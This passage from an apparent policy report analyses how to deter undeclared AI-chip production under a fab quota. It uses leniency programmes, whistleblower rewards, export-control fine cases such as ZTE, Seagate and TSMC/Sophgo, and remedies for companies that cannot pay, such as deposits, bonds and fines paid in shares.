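Most workers who handle undeclared wafers would notice nothing wrong. Modern fabs move wafers between machines automatically, and a technician has no reason to compare a batch number with the quota. Only people who plan the run, falsify its records or see figures that don't match would know. Nobody has published a count of these people, so the table gives rough guesses for a run of 100,000 accelerators.

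| Group | What they would see or falsify | People |
|---|---|---|
| Production planners | Extra wafer starts | 3–8 |
| Process, yield and test engineers | True yields and test maps | 8–20 |
| Mask makers | Extra or mislabelled mask sets | 0–5 |
| Packaging staff | Dies with no declared order | 8–20 |
| Buyers and suppliers of memory and substrates | 800,000 extra memory stacks | 5–12 |
| Sales, shipping and finance staff | Unlisted customers and payments | 8–15 |
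| Executives and database managers | The plan and the altered records | 5–10 |

The total is roughly 40 to 90 people, depending on how the fab cheats. A fab that understates its yield needs no extra wafers or masks, so it can leave most planners and mask makers out of the scheme.

If 50 people know about the run and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 39 percent in one year and 63 percent in two. With 20 people, the one-year figure is 18 percent. If half of all reports lead to punishment and inspectors would catch the run 20 percent of the time anyway, 50 informed people raise the chance of punishment, p, to 0.36 within a year. The minimum penalty in the base example then falls from $200,000 per chip to about $112,000. The real chances are not independent, because the company would choose loyal people and they would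 watch one another.

### The race to confess

Antitrust authorities exploit this weakness with leniency programmes, which spare a conspirator that confesses. The US Justice Department started one in 1978, but it kept so much discretion that few firms applied. Under its 1993 revision, the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins automatically escapes all criminal penalties, and so do its managers and employees who cooperate. If an investigation has already begun, the first to confess can still escape, provided the department lacks evidence likely to secure a conviction. Later confessors can only bargain for a reduced penalty. Since 1994, a manager has also been able to seek leniency alone, which leaves the company and its other managers open to prosecution.

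A foundry and a designer that shared an undeclared run would face a similar choice. Suppose each would owe $10 billion if caught, p (the chance that inspectors find the run) is 0.2, and each expects to earn another $3 billion from later runs. If the foundry is sure the designer will stay silent, it stays silent too, because silence costs it an expected $2 billion while confessing costs it the $3 billion of future profit. But if the designer confesses first, the foundry loses both the $10 billion and the future profit. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the penalty. On these numbers, the foundry should confess once it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the designer will. Even if inspectors could never find the run themselves, the foundry should confess once it puts that chance above three in eight.

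Spagnolo's central argument in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* is that a conspiracy lasts only while each member expects more from continuing than from betraying the others, because members can't enforce their agreement in court. Authorities can therefore break up a conspiracy with penalties far below those needed to make it unprofitable. Spagnolo favours giving the whole benefit to the first member to confess, and his own model adds to amnesty a reward equal to the fines the others pay. According to the summary in *The impact of leniency and whistle-blowing programs on cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2006), this deters every cartel at no cost to the authority if the maximum fine is high enough.

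Under a quota, the designer and the foundry could exploit such a reward by cheating together, having one confess and secretly splitting the money. The designer's $10 billion fine would go to the foundry, so the two together would pay nothing. To deter this, the authority would at least have to confiscate the profit from both.

### When leniency makes cheating cheaper

Leniency can also weaken deterrence, because it lowers the fine a conspirator expects to pay. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models an authority with a fixed budget that reviews some industries and, if no firm confesses, proves guilt only some of the time. Cartel members either never confess or all confess whenever a review opens, and they resume colluding afterwards. Every firm that cooperates gets the reduced fine.

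The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose inspectors open a case against 30 percent of undeclared runs and, without a confession, win two-thirds of those cases. With F at $200,000, the expected penalty is $40,000 per chip, which equals the rent. If every partner instead confesses once a case opens and pays a quarter of the penalty, the authority wins every case, but the expected penalty falls to 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000, and cheating becomes very profitable. If three partners share the penalty equally and only the first to confess escapes, the other two still pay about $133,000 per chip between them. Since a confession makes conviction certain, the expected penalty returns to $40,000.

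Motta and Polo concluded that leniency is worth using when the authority can't afford to prevent collusion outright, because it ends more cartels and shortens investigations. It fails if the authority is so short of money that firms don't fear conviction. In their model it also fails if only firms that confess before an investigation can benefit, since a firm nobody suspects has no reason to give up its profits. American experience contradicts this last result, as Spagnolo reports that more than half of the applications after 1993 arrived before an investigation had begun. The model treats firms as identical and leaves out the quarrels and loss of trust that occur among real conspirators.

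### What happened after the 1993 reform

The Justice Department received about one leniency application a year before the reform and up to three a month after it. This rise in confessions doesn't show that fewer cartels formed, because, as Spagnolo points out, there could have been more cartels to report.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, separated leniency's effect on detection from its effect on deterrence. If leniency helps authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller tested this on every US cartel indictment and "information" (a criminal charge filed without a grand jury) from 1985 to 2005, and found both the jump and the fall. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that the leniency reform raised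 the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent. Because he could observe only discovered cartels, the estimate for cartel formation depends on the model, and the fall in discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better.

Results from Europe are weaker. A study by Steffen Brenner, described by Spagnolo, found that the European Union's less generous 1996 programme produced useful information but had no significant effect on how quickly cartels broke up. Of the 14 cases in which the EU granted substantial leniency, only five were new. The others involved international cartels that American prosecutors had already found. After the EU made full amnesty automatic for the first firm to confess in 2002, it received about 140 applications in little more than three years, compared with 16 applications for immunity in the previous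 six years.

Laboratory experiments can measure how many cartels leniency prevents. In an experiment by Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent, which Spagnolo reviews, leniency reduced the number of cartels and shortened the lives of the rest, but convicted groups were as likely as before to collude again. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, also found that leniency improved deterrence, but it made the surviving cartels more stable, apparently because members expected harsher treatment from each other after a betrayal. Under a chip quota, leniency might likewise reduce the number of undeclared production runs, with the remaining ones carried out by partners who trust each other.

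By 2019, competition lawyers and economists were debating an apparent decline in leniency applications, and the CPI Chronicle (2019) carried several articles on it. One common explanation is that amnesty from a fine doesn't protect a firm from its customers' lawsuits. A foundry that confessed to a quota authority could likewise face export sanctions in one country and prosecution in another, so an amnesty would have to bind every party to the agreement.

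### Which company would confess

Offering companies leniency for informing on each other works only if at least two are guilty. TSMC could hide dies without a partner until it needed memory and a buyer. Before then, only its employees could confess.

The designer would know the most, because it has the customers and would probably organise the covert run. It would also have the most to lose by confessing, because it earns most of the profit and depends on a foundry it can't easily replace. A cartel member, by contrast, usually gains when a rival gets into trouble. Authorities often hesitate to grant leniency to ringleaders, and the American programme excluded them. That rule would suit a quota badly, because it would probably exclude the best-informed conspirator. In a model of plea bargaining that Spagnolo discusses, the prosecutor does best by offering the most culpable defendant the best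 deal, since that defendant can incriminate the most people. Conspirators might respond by giving the best-informed partner an even larger share of the profit.

An independent packaging company is more likely to confess. It would earn perhaps $1,000 per accelerator but share liability for a $200,000 penalty, so amnesty would be worth far more to it than the income from the work. A memory maker is in a similar position if it knows where its memory stacks are going, though it may avoid finding out.

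Brokers are likely to talk because they are numerous, poorly paid relative to the final price, and easy to replace. They can identify buyers, but few could say which fab made the chips or falsified the records.

A toolmaker such as ASML might notice exposures that don't match the declared output, but it would have committed no offence, so amnesty would give it no reason to report them. Reporting would also risk angering one of its largest customers. The agreement could instead oblige toolmakers to report discrepancies and penalise them for staying silent.

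### Bounties for individuals

Individuals may be easier to recruit as informants than companies. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic argue that rewarding employees who report an offence makes it more expensive, because a guilty firm must bribe everyone who knows about it. The firm might respond by keeping informed staff for too long, since each replacement adds another person to bribe.

The reward has to be large. In 2002, Korea began offering up to about $20,000 for cartel tips and received none. After it raised the maximum to about $100,000 in November 2003, it received five tips in a year and a half. Spagnolo considered even the next maximum, $1 million, too low for people who might never work in their industry again.

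The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In fiscal 2024 it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, including about $98 million split between two, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. In fiscal 2025 the total fell to just over $60 million for 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that awards more than doubled the following year. These swings come partly from a few very large cases. The totals show that people will report their employers for money, but not how much fraud the programme prevents.

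The United States now also pays bounties for reporting antitrust crimes, through a programme that the Justice Department and the Postal Service launched in 2025. Whistleblowers receive 15 to 30 percent of recoveries of at least $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but only for crimes that affect the Postal Service. The programme made its first award in January 2026, $1 million from a $3.28 million fine for rigging online auctions of used cars. A Justice Department official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026).

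### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

Congress is considering a similar scheme for export controls. The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would require the Commerce Department to set up a reward programme within 120 days of enactment. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, with no dollar cap, and would not need to be US citizens. They could report anonymously, though the department could require their names before paying them. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

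The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). In June the Senate's version was still pending in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). Interest in chip legislation revived in early December after a scandal at Nvidia, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

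The bill would help a fab quota only indirectly, because it rewards reports of illegal exports, not excess production. It also bases awards only on fines, so an informant whose tip led inspectors to seize 100,000 chips would receive nothing if no fine followed. Compliance staff and internal auditors might be the first to see a false yield figure, but they generally can't claim an award unless they have reported the problem internally and waited 120 days, or have reason to fear serious financial harm or obstruction. An undeclared die may reach a customer before the 120 days are over.

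### The price of silence

In the base example, the penalty for the run is $20 billion, so a reward of 10 percent is $2 billion. If any informed employee could claim it, the company would have to offer each of them about as much to stay silent. Two such payments would use up the $4 billion gain. If the reward were capped at $50 million, the company could use the same gain to buy the silence of up to 80 people, which covers most of the range of 40 to 90 people.

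The company also has to allow for being caught anyway. If k employees know and the reward is a share b of the penalty, the run loses money when

F × (p + kb) > r.

With p at 0.2, b at 0.1 and two informed employees, the minimum F falls from $200,000 to $100,000 per chip. With 20 employees it falls to about $18,000, or 9 percent of the original figure. Paolo Buccirossi and Spagnolo similarly estimated that rewards could reduce the minimum deterrent fine for cartels to less than 10 percent of earlier estimates.

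In practice, buying an employee's silence would cost less than the formula suggests. An employee who gives a report an even chance of success, expects to wait four years for the money and discounts it at 15 percent a year, compounded continuously, would value the $2 billion reward at about $550 million. The company could then afford to bribe seven such employees instead of two. If it could pay only $5 billion of the fine, the reward would shrink to $500 million. Loyalty and fear would lower the price further, and the company could pay in shares that would lose their value if the run were discovered. But a bribed employee could still demand more later, or take the bribe and report the run anyway.

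The reward may still need a cap. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026), so governments might balk at paying one engineer $2 billion. Most people would report for far less. The argument for a very large reward is that the company would have to pay insiders more to stay silent. A cap of $200 million would preserve some of that effect, because the company could afford only 20 such payments.

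Large rewards also tempt informants to wait. If the award is 10 percent of a $200,000 penalty per chip, each further undeclared chip adds $20,000 to it. Regulators can discourage waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC did with eight awards in fiscal 2025. Paying only the first informant also helps, because anyone who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague.

### False reports and retaliation

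About 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025 came from two people. Repeated weak reports waste investigators' time, and the Senate bill would let the Commerce Department ban people who make them. It would also limit rewards to information given under penalty of perjury.

A deliberate lie is more dangerous. An employee could report a month of genuinely low yield as theft, perhaps with altered test data. Economic models of whistleblowing suggest that higher rewards need harsher penalties for fabrication, because courts may otherwise demand stronger proof in every case. A quota authority can check claims more easily than an antitrust agency because it can count the scrap and retest a sample, whereas a false account of a private conversation is hard to disprove. It should treat a tip as a reason to inspect and never as sufficient proof.

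Honest informants often suffer for years. Spagnolo cites case studies in which employers across an industry shunned them, and friends and relatives turned against them. The Senate bill would give an employee who wins a retaliation case reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. An engineer who earned $150,000 a year and lost two years' work would receive $600,000 in back pay, plus interest. But very few companies run leading-edge fabs, so the engineer might never find another job in the industry, and could lose $3 million over 20 years.

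American whistleblower protections may not cover workers at fabs abroad. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a US appeals court ruled that the SEC whistleblower programme's protection against retaliation did not cover a Taiwanese compliance officer who worked for Siemens in China. A quota agreement would therefore have to require each host state to protect informants under its own law. It should also guarantee informants a minimum payment that doesn't depend on collecting the fine. In 2025, the SEC credited one informant with saving its staff significant time but paid no award because it had not collected any money.

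Employees who took part in the covert run know the most about it, so they need protection from prosecution as well as a reward. The Senate bill offers them no immunity. The SEC pays whistleblowers who took part in a violation but may reduce their awards, as it did in four cases in fiscal 2025. Treating participants too harshly would help the company keep them silent, because an employee who had accepted one bribe would then risk too much by confessing.

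### Secrecy laws and state-ordered runs

A report about a fab will usually contain trade secrets, such as yields. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose these in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't list international inspectors. In Taiwan, people who pass core chip technology to hostile foreign powers can face up to 12 years in prison, so an engineer there might hesitate to contact an international authority that employed Chinese inspectors. The agreement should require every party to exempt reports to the authority from its trade secret laws, and the authority should ask for counts of wafers and dies rather than manufacturing recipes.

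When a government has ordered the run, it can easily keep employees silent by classifying the fab's records, confiscating passports and threatening families. The authority may also have no fine from which to pay a reward, so the other parties would need to finance a fund in advance. Some employees would refuse the money because they considered the run patriotic.

Informants may risk abduction and prison. After the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu described Israel's secret weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Asylum may not protect such people, because the 1951 Refugee Convention covers persecution for reasons such as political opinion, and a host country may regard a prosecution for leaking secrets as ordinary law enforcement. The parties could promise residence to informants and their families before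 anyone comes forward.

Getting insiders out of the country is difficult. In 2002, the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and to help their families leave too. Quota inspectors could ask for the same power. They could also routinely interview large numbers of fab staff in private. If they spoke to 200 employees each year, the government would find it harder to identify which of them had reported overproduction.

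## Fines on chipmakers

An insider's report deters little if the resulting fine is small or the company can't pay it. The closest evidence on fining chipmakers comes from US export controls, where BIS and the Justice Department punish companies for selling technology to barred buyers.

### Penalties in export-control cases

The table compares the total penalty in the main cases with the value of the illegal trade.

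| Company and settlement date | Value of trade | Penalty | Ratio | Years from first and last offence | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, March 2017 | About $32 million of US goods | $1.19 billion, of which $300 million suspended | 37 | 7 and 1 | Guilty plea, suspended seven-year denial order |
| ZTE, June 2018 | None (false statements) | $1 billion, plus $400 million in escrow | – | 1.5 and 0.9 | New leadership, outside compliance team, suspended ten-year denial order |
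| Seagate, April 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 2.7 and 1.6 | Audits, suspended five-year denial order |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $45 million | About $141 million | 3.1 | 10.4 and 4.3 | Guilty plea, probation |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | 5.3 and 3.6 | Audits, suspended three-year denial order |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | 5.8 and 1.7 | Self-disclosed, no prosecution |

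ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had sent American goods to Iran. Its ratio of 37 makes the penalty look harsher than it was, because the goods went into networks that ZTE was building under contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2017 settlement included a denial order, which bars a company from receiving or trading goods covered by US export controls. BIS suspended the order on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement.

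In April 2018, BIS activated the order because ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business. In June the Commerce Department agreed to replace the order with the terms in the table, and it lifted the ban in July. The episode shows that a denial order can be much stronger than a fine, but also that a government may withdraw the order quickly.

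Deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the profit, and on that measure the cases look more alike. Seagate sold 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei after its only two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. The penalty was more than twice the estimated net profit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), so a company facing the same choice would break even at a detection probability just below 0.5. Bosch made $11.4 million on its sales of sensors and software to Huawei, according to Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026). Its break-even probability was 0.31.

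The other two figures depend on assumed margins. If Applied Materials earned its usual gross margin of about 47 percent on the tools it sent to the Chinese foundry SMIC, the break-even p was 0.23. For Cadence, which sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, a 90 percent margin gives a break-even p of 0.29. All four break-even values exceed the p of 0.2 in the base example, so at that p none of these penalties would have removed the expected profit. The threat of a denial order would have added to the expected loss, but nobody can measure by how much.

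The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely demands the legal maximum fine, which is usually twice the value of the trade. Seagate, for example, paid about 14 percent of its maximum. Applied Materials paid the full maximum (BIS, *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026), but this equalled only about two weeks of its 2025 profit. The company had tried to avoid the licence requirement by finishing the tools in South Korea, but BIS decided that the requirement still applied, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

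Companies that report their own violations pay smaller fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes a penalty of exactly half the value of the trade, which was a quarter of the maximum. BIS credited about $3.6 million of repaid profit against the penalty. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, disclosed about $2.8 million of transfers to SMIC and paid $1.5 million, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. It could have been fined up to $5.7 million, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

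Enforcement has become tougher. Kharon describes a surge of penalties in early 2026, almost all for sales to SMIC. In November, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) claimed in a joint statement that monetary penalties had increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. They gave no totals or time periods, and they issued the statement while defending their handling of a smuggling investigation.

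### TSMC and Sophgo

The export-control case that most resembles an undeclared run involves TSMC, which said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. According to ThePrint, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910B AI processor in October 2024 and found a TSMC chip inside. The chip matched one TSMC was making for the Chinese designer Sophgo. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. That month, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have been diverted, according to TSMC's 2025 annual report.

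Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost 3 million dies of the Sophgo design, and that most had probably ended up with Huawei. According to the Taipei Times (2025), he argued that TSMC should not have made such a chip for a company headquartered in China. TSMC states in its annual report that a foundry may be unable to check what a chip can do or who ends up using it.

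In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) links that figure to the rule allowing fines of twice the transaction value. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the case would end.

No penalty had become public by early December 2026, more than two years after the teardown. In December 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but cited only the Reuters report from April. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the same report in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In its annual report, TSMC says it continues to cooperate with the authorities and lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. Some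 Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 2026, according to a source cited by The Straits Times.

Even a $1 billion fine would be small compared with what the chips were worth to Huawei. If $1 billion was twice the value of the trade, TSMC received about $170 per die, and the fine would be about $330 per die. Reuters reported in 2024 that a 910B sold for more than 120,000 yuan, or about $17,000. The fine might still exceed TSMC's profit, but it would do nothing to deter Huawei, which kept the chips. In October 2025, TechInsights was still finding TSMC-made parts in Huawei's newer 910C processor.

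### A ceiling of twice the transaction value

US law allows BIS to impose a civil fine of twice the value of a transaction or a fixed sum per violation (about $374,000 in 2025), whichever is greater. Suppose a quota agreement adopted the twice-value rule. If an accelerator sells for P and costs c to make, the profit is P − c and the maximum fine is 2P, so deterrence requires

p > (P − c) / 2P.

In the base example, the maximum fine is $100,000 per chip and p must be at least 0.40. The table shows how this minimum changes with the price, and how much it falls if the authority also confiscates the profit. The production cost stays at $10,000.

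| Price | Maximum fine | Minimum p, fine only | Minimum p, fine plus profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $50,000 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| $200,000 | $400,000 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Because the fine rises with the price of chips, the minimum p never exceeds 0.5, however scarce chips become. But a quota authority would still have to catch and punish nearly half of all undeclared runs. With a four-year delay before the fine and the 15 percent discount rate used earlier, the minimum p in the base example would rise to 0.73.

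The size of the fine also depends on which transaction the authority values. TSMC receives about $2,040 for each B200, including packaging. A fine of twice that, about $4,100, is enough to remove TSMC's ordinary margin if p is at least one-third. But if the designer secretly paid TSMC another $10,000 per accelerator, that fine would not deter TSMC even if it were certain to pay it. The two companies could also falsify an invoice to lower the fine. Valuing every undeclared die at the legal price of the finished accelerator would solve both problems.

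BIS counted 429 violations for Seagate's 7.4 million drives and 56 for Applied Materials. A quota law could raise the maximum fine further by making every undeclared accelerator a separate violation. The fixed sum would then allow a fine of $374,000 per chip, and p would need to be only 0.11 in the base example. For chips priced above $187,000, twice the value would be the higher limit.

Criminal penalties can also take the total above the civil ceiling, as they did for Cadence. Applying Cadence's ratio of 3.1 to the base example would give a penalty of about $155,000 per chip and a minimum p of 0.26. But prosecutors need stronger proof than BIS does, so p may fall when they seek a conviction.

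European Union antitrust law instead caps fines at 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12.2 billion. That is $122,000 per chip for a run of 100,000 but only $61,000 per chip for a run of 200,000, so a turnover cap weakens marginal deterrence.

### Companies that can't pay

At $200,000 per chip, the fine for a run of one million accelerators would be $200 billion. The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that someone who can't pay in full treats any liability above his assets as equal to them. He therefore takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. Shavell wrote about accidents, but the same reasoning applies to deliberate cheating.

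If a company with assets A makes n undeclared chips, it can lose at most A/n per chip. Fines can therefore deter only runs smaller than

n = pA / r.

If p is 0.2 and r is $40,000, the limit is one chip for every $200,000 of assets. TSMC had equity of NT$5.46 trillion, or about $174 billion, at the end of 2025. The table compares TSMC with the other main chipmakers, using rounded figures from company accounts.

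| Company | Equity, end of 2025 | Net profit, 2025 | Largest run that fines can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 billion | $32 billion | 1.5 million |
| TSMC | $174 billion | $55 billion | 870,000 |
| Intel | $115 billion | Small loss | 575,000 |
| SMIC | $21 billion | $0.7 billion | 105,000 |

A run of a million accelerators would thus slightly exceed TSMC's limit. TSMC has also become richer since then, as its profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 68.7 percent higher than a year earlier. A million accelerators would be almost a quarter of the output of the 240,000-wafer-a-year fab, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. For TSMC, the judgment-proof problem is serious mainly when p is very low. If p were 0.04, fines could deter it only from runs of fewer than 174,000 accelerators.

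The $20 billion penalty in the base example would cost TSMC between four and five months of profit, but it would take almost all of SMIC's equity. A small company set up to package stolen dies might have almost nothing to lose, so fines would barely affect it.

Equity also overstates how much a company could pay quickly. Much of a chipmaker's equity is in specialised plants, which few buyers could run and which would be worth less under a production limit. At the end of 2025, TSMC had about $98 billion in cash and marketable securities, Samsung almost as much, Intel about $37 billion, and SMIC far less. A $200 billion penalty would use up all of TSMC's cash and securities, plus nearly two years of profit at the 2025 rate.

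Payment by instalments makes a large fine easier to collect but weakens it. Seagate agreed to pay the fine reported in *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* (Shilov, 2023) at $15 million a quarter for five years. At a discount rate of 15 percent, those payments were equivalent to a single payment of about $211 million at the time of the settlement. By the same calculation, a $200 billion penalty paid over ten years would be equivalent to about $104 billion paid upfront.

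### Why authorities might settle for less

Authorities often reduce fines that a company can't afford. BIS's penalty guidelines allow it to defer or suspend payment for a violator with limited means. The European Commission can reduce an antitrust fine in exceptional cases if the full amount would irretrievably endanger the company's viability. These rules protect workers and creditors who had no part in the offence, but a foundry that expected an investigation could exploit them by borrowing heavily or paying its owners a large dividend. If it distributed half its equity, it would halve the largest run that fines could deter. The agreement could prevent this by forbidding large dividends when a quota holder's equity falls below a set level.

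A chipmaker might also try to recover the fine by raising its prices. In theory, this would fail if the company already charged the most profitable price, because a fine for past conduct doesn't change the cost of making the next wafer. But TSMC may charge less than it could in order to keep customers loyal, and a fine would give it a reason to charge more. Recovering $20 billion in a year would require a price increase of about 16 percent, based on its 2025 revenue. If customers ended up paying half the fine, the effective penalty would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 per chip, and most of them would be paying for an offence they knew nothing about.

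The greatest doubt is whether a government would fine its main supplier heavily enough to ruin it. Neither Intel nor Samsung could quickly replace TSMC. The US government also wants TSMC's investment. TSMC pledged an extra $100 billion for American plants while the Sophgo investigation was open, as TrendForce noted. Gibson Dunn (2026) describes a trade agreement of January 2026 under which Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion in the United States. This doesn't prove that the investment delayed a penalty, but TSMC's managers could reasonably expect a government with so much at stake to accept a smaller one.

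Such expectations weaken deterrence. If managers see an even chance that the authorities will cut a $200,000 penalty to $50,000, the expected penalty after a conviction is $125,000, and the minimum p in the base example rises from 0.2 to 0.32. ZTE obtained its reprieve although American customers hardly depended on it, so a dominant foundry would have even more reason to expect one. A smaller penalty that the authorities always collect may therefore deter overproduction better than an enormous one that managers don't expect them to enforce.

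### Deposits held in advance

A deposit makes fines easier and faster to collect. ZTE's 2018 settlement, for example, required the company to place $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms again. A quota authority could require a deposit before the first violation, as a condition of receiving any quota.

The deposit should cover the largest run that inspectors might miss. At the fab with 240,000 wafers a year, enough dies for 237,000 accelerators could go undetected within the tolerance band in an average year. At $200,000 each, the deposit would be $47 billion, nearly half of TSMC's cash at the end of 2025. The annual cost is much lower, because the company still owns the money. If the deposit earned 4 percent and the company's capital cost 10 percent, the deposit would cost the company $2.8 billion a year, or about $660 for each of the fab's 4.3 million accelerators.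 That is less than 2 percent of the $40,000 rent, and the designers who collect the rent could contribute.

A deposit also makes leniency harder, since the authority would have to decide to return money instead of deciding to ruin a company. But the host state might refuse to let $47 billion leave the country, or might seize it if the agreement broke down. An honest fab would worry about losing the deposit through a mistaken accusation. The parties would need to agree in advance on a neutral bank and an independent tribunal. Once a company had made enough undeclared chips to lose the whole deposit, the deposit would no longer deter it from making more, so the authority would still need the power to fine the company.

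### Insurance and bonds

Shavell also considered compulsory insurance as a solution. If the insurer can observe how careful a company is, it can charge careless companies more, which restores some of the incentive to take care that companies lose when they have too few assets. If it can't, insurance may weaken that incentive further, because the company no longer risks even its own assets.

Insurance suits accidental overruns, such as a batch mistakenly left out of the accounts, but not planned cheating, because the insurer would pay a penalty meant for the company. For this reason, many legal systems forbid insurance against fines for deliberate offences. A surety bond would work better, because the bank or insurer that guarantees payment to the authority then recovers the money from the company. The guarantor would lose money if the company went bankrupt, so it would have reason to demand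 collateral and inspect the fab's accounts. However, even a group of guarantors probably wouldn't accept $47 billion of exposure to one company.

Chipmakers could instead guarantee each other. American nuclear operators do this under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. The combined cover is about $16 billion. In a similar pool, each chipmaker would have reason to watch the others. But the nuclear pool works because it spreads the cost over dozens of reactors, and in advanced logic chips TSMC would mainly be guaranteeing itself.

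### Parents and customers

A company can limit its losses by running a risky plant through a subsidiary with few assets. The settlements with Seagate and Applied Materials each covered both the American company and an Asian subsidiary, and EU antitrust law presumes that a parent is responsible for a subsidiary it wholly owns. A quota agreement could remove the remaining doubt about the parent's liability by requiring it to guarantee payment of any fines before the fab receives its quota. Joint ventures would need a rule for dividing the guarantee, since a minority investor may have no control over production.

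Making the designer liable would put far more money within reach of fines. Nvidia made a profit of about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, more than twice TSMC's profit for 2025. The designer also collects most of the scarcity rent, so it should bear most of the penalty when it takes part in overproduction.

A foundry might also sell finished accelerators without the designer's knowledge. A designer that was liable regardless of fault would watch its foundry closely, but it could lose billions because of someone else's fraud. The agreement could excuse designers that had checked their orders against the foundry's output and reported any differences. It should not excuse a designer that received the undeclared chips.

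The Sophgo case shows the limits of fining a foundry's customers. If Sophgo deceived TSMC, it deserves the larger penalty, but a young chip designer could hardly pay $1 billion, and an American court would struggle to collect it in China. A fine on the foundry would be easier to collect. Holding the foundry responsible for its customers' lies would encourage it to refuse doubtful orders, though probably also some honest ones from small companies.

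### Penalties paid in shares

A company short of cash could pay in new shares. The legal scholar John Coffee proposed such "equity fines" in 1981. The company would issue shares to a public fund, diluting existing owners' stakes without taking the cash it needs to operate. This would make a large penalty on a sole supplier more credible, since the fab would stay open.

A penalty paid in shares also draws on future profits, which don't appear in a company's equity. In early 2026, investors valued TSMC at more than $1.5 trillion, almost nine times its equity at the end of 2025. At that valuation, a $200 billion penalty would require new shares equal to about 13 percent of the enlarged company. Managers who hold shares would lose too. The share price would probably fall when the covert run became public, so the authority should set the number of shares using the price before discovery. Otherwise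 it would either collect too little or take a much larger part of the company.

The authority should sell the shares soon, because as a shareholder it would profit from high chip prices and from keeping any further violation quiet. Non-voting shares would ease fears that a rival government might gain influence over the fab. State ownership is harder to deal with. The US government acquired about 10 percent of Intel in 2025, and Taiwan's National Development Fund holds about 6 percent of TSMC, so diluting either company's shares would cost its home government money. SMIC's state investors might refuse to recognise the new shares.

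## Criminal liability of executives and engineers

A fine on a chipmaker falls on its shareholders, but managers and engineers decide whether to make undeclared chips. A manager may collect a bonus for the extra sales and leave years before the company pays the fine. Only the state can imprison him, while the company can do little more than dismiss him and sue him for whatever he owns, as Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in a 1993 article.

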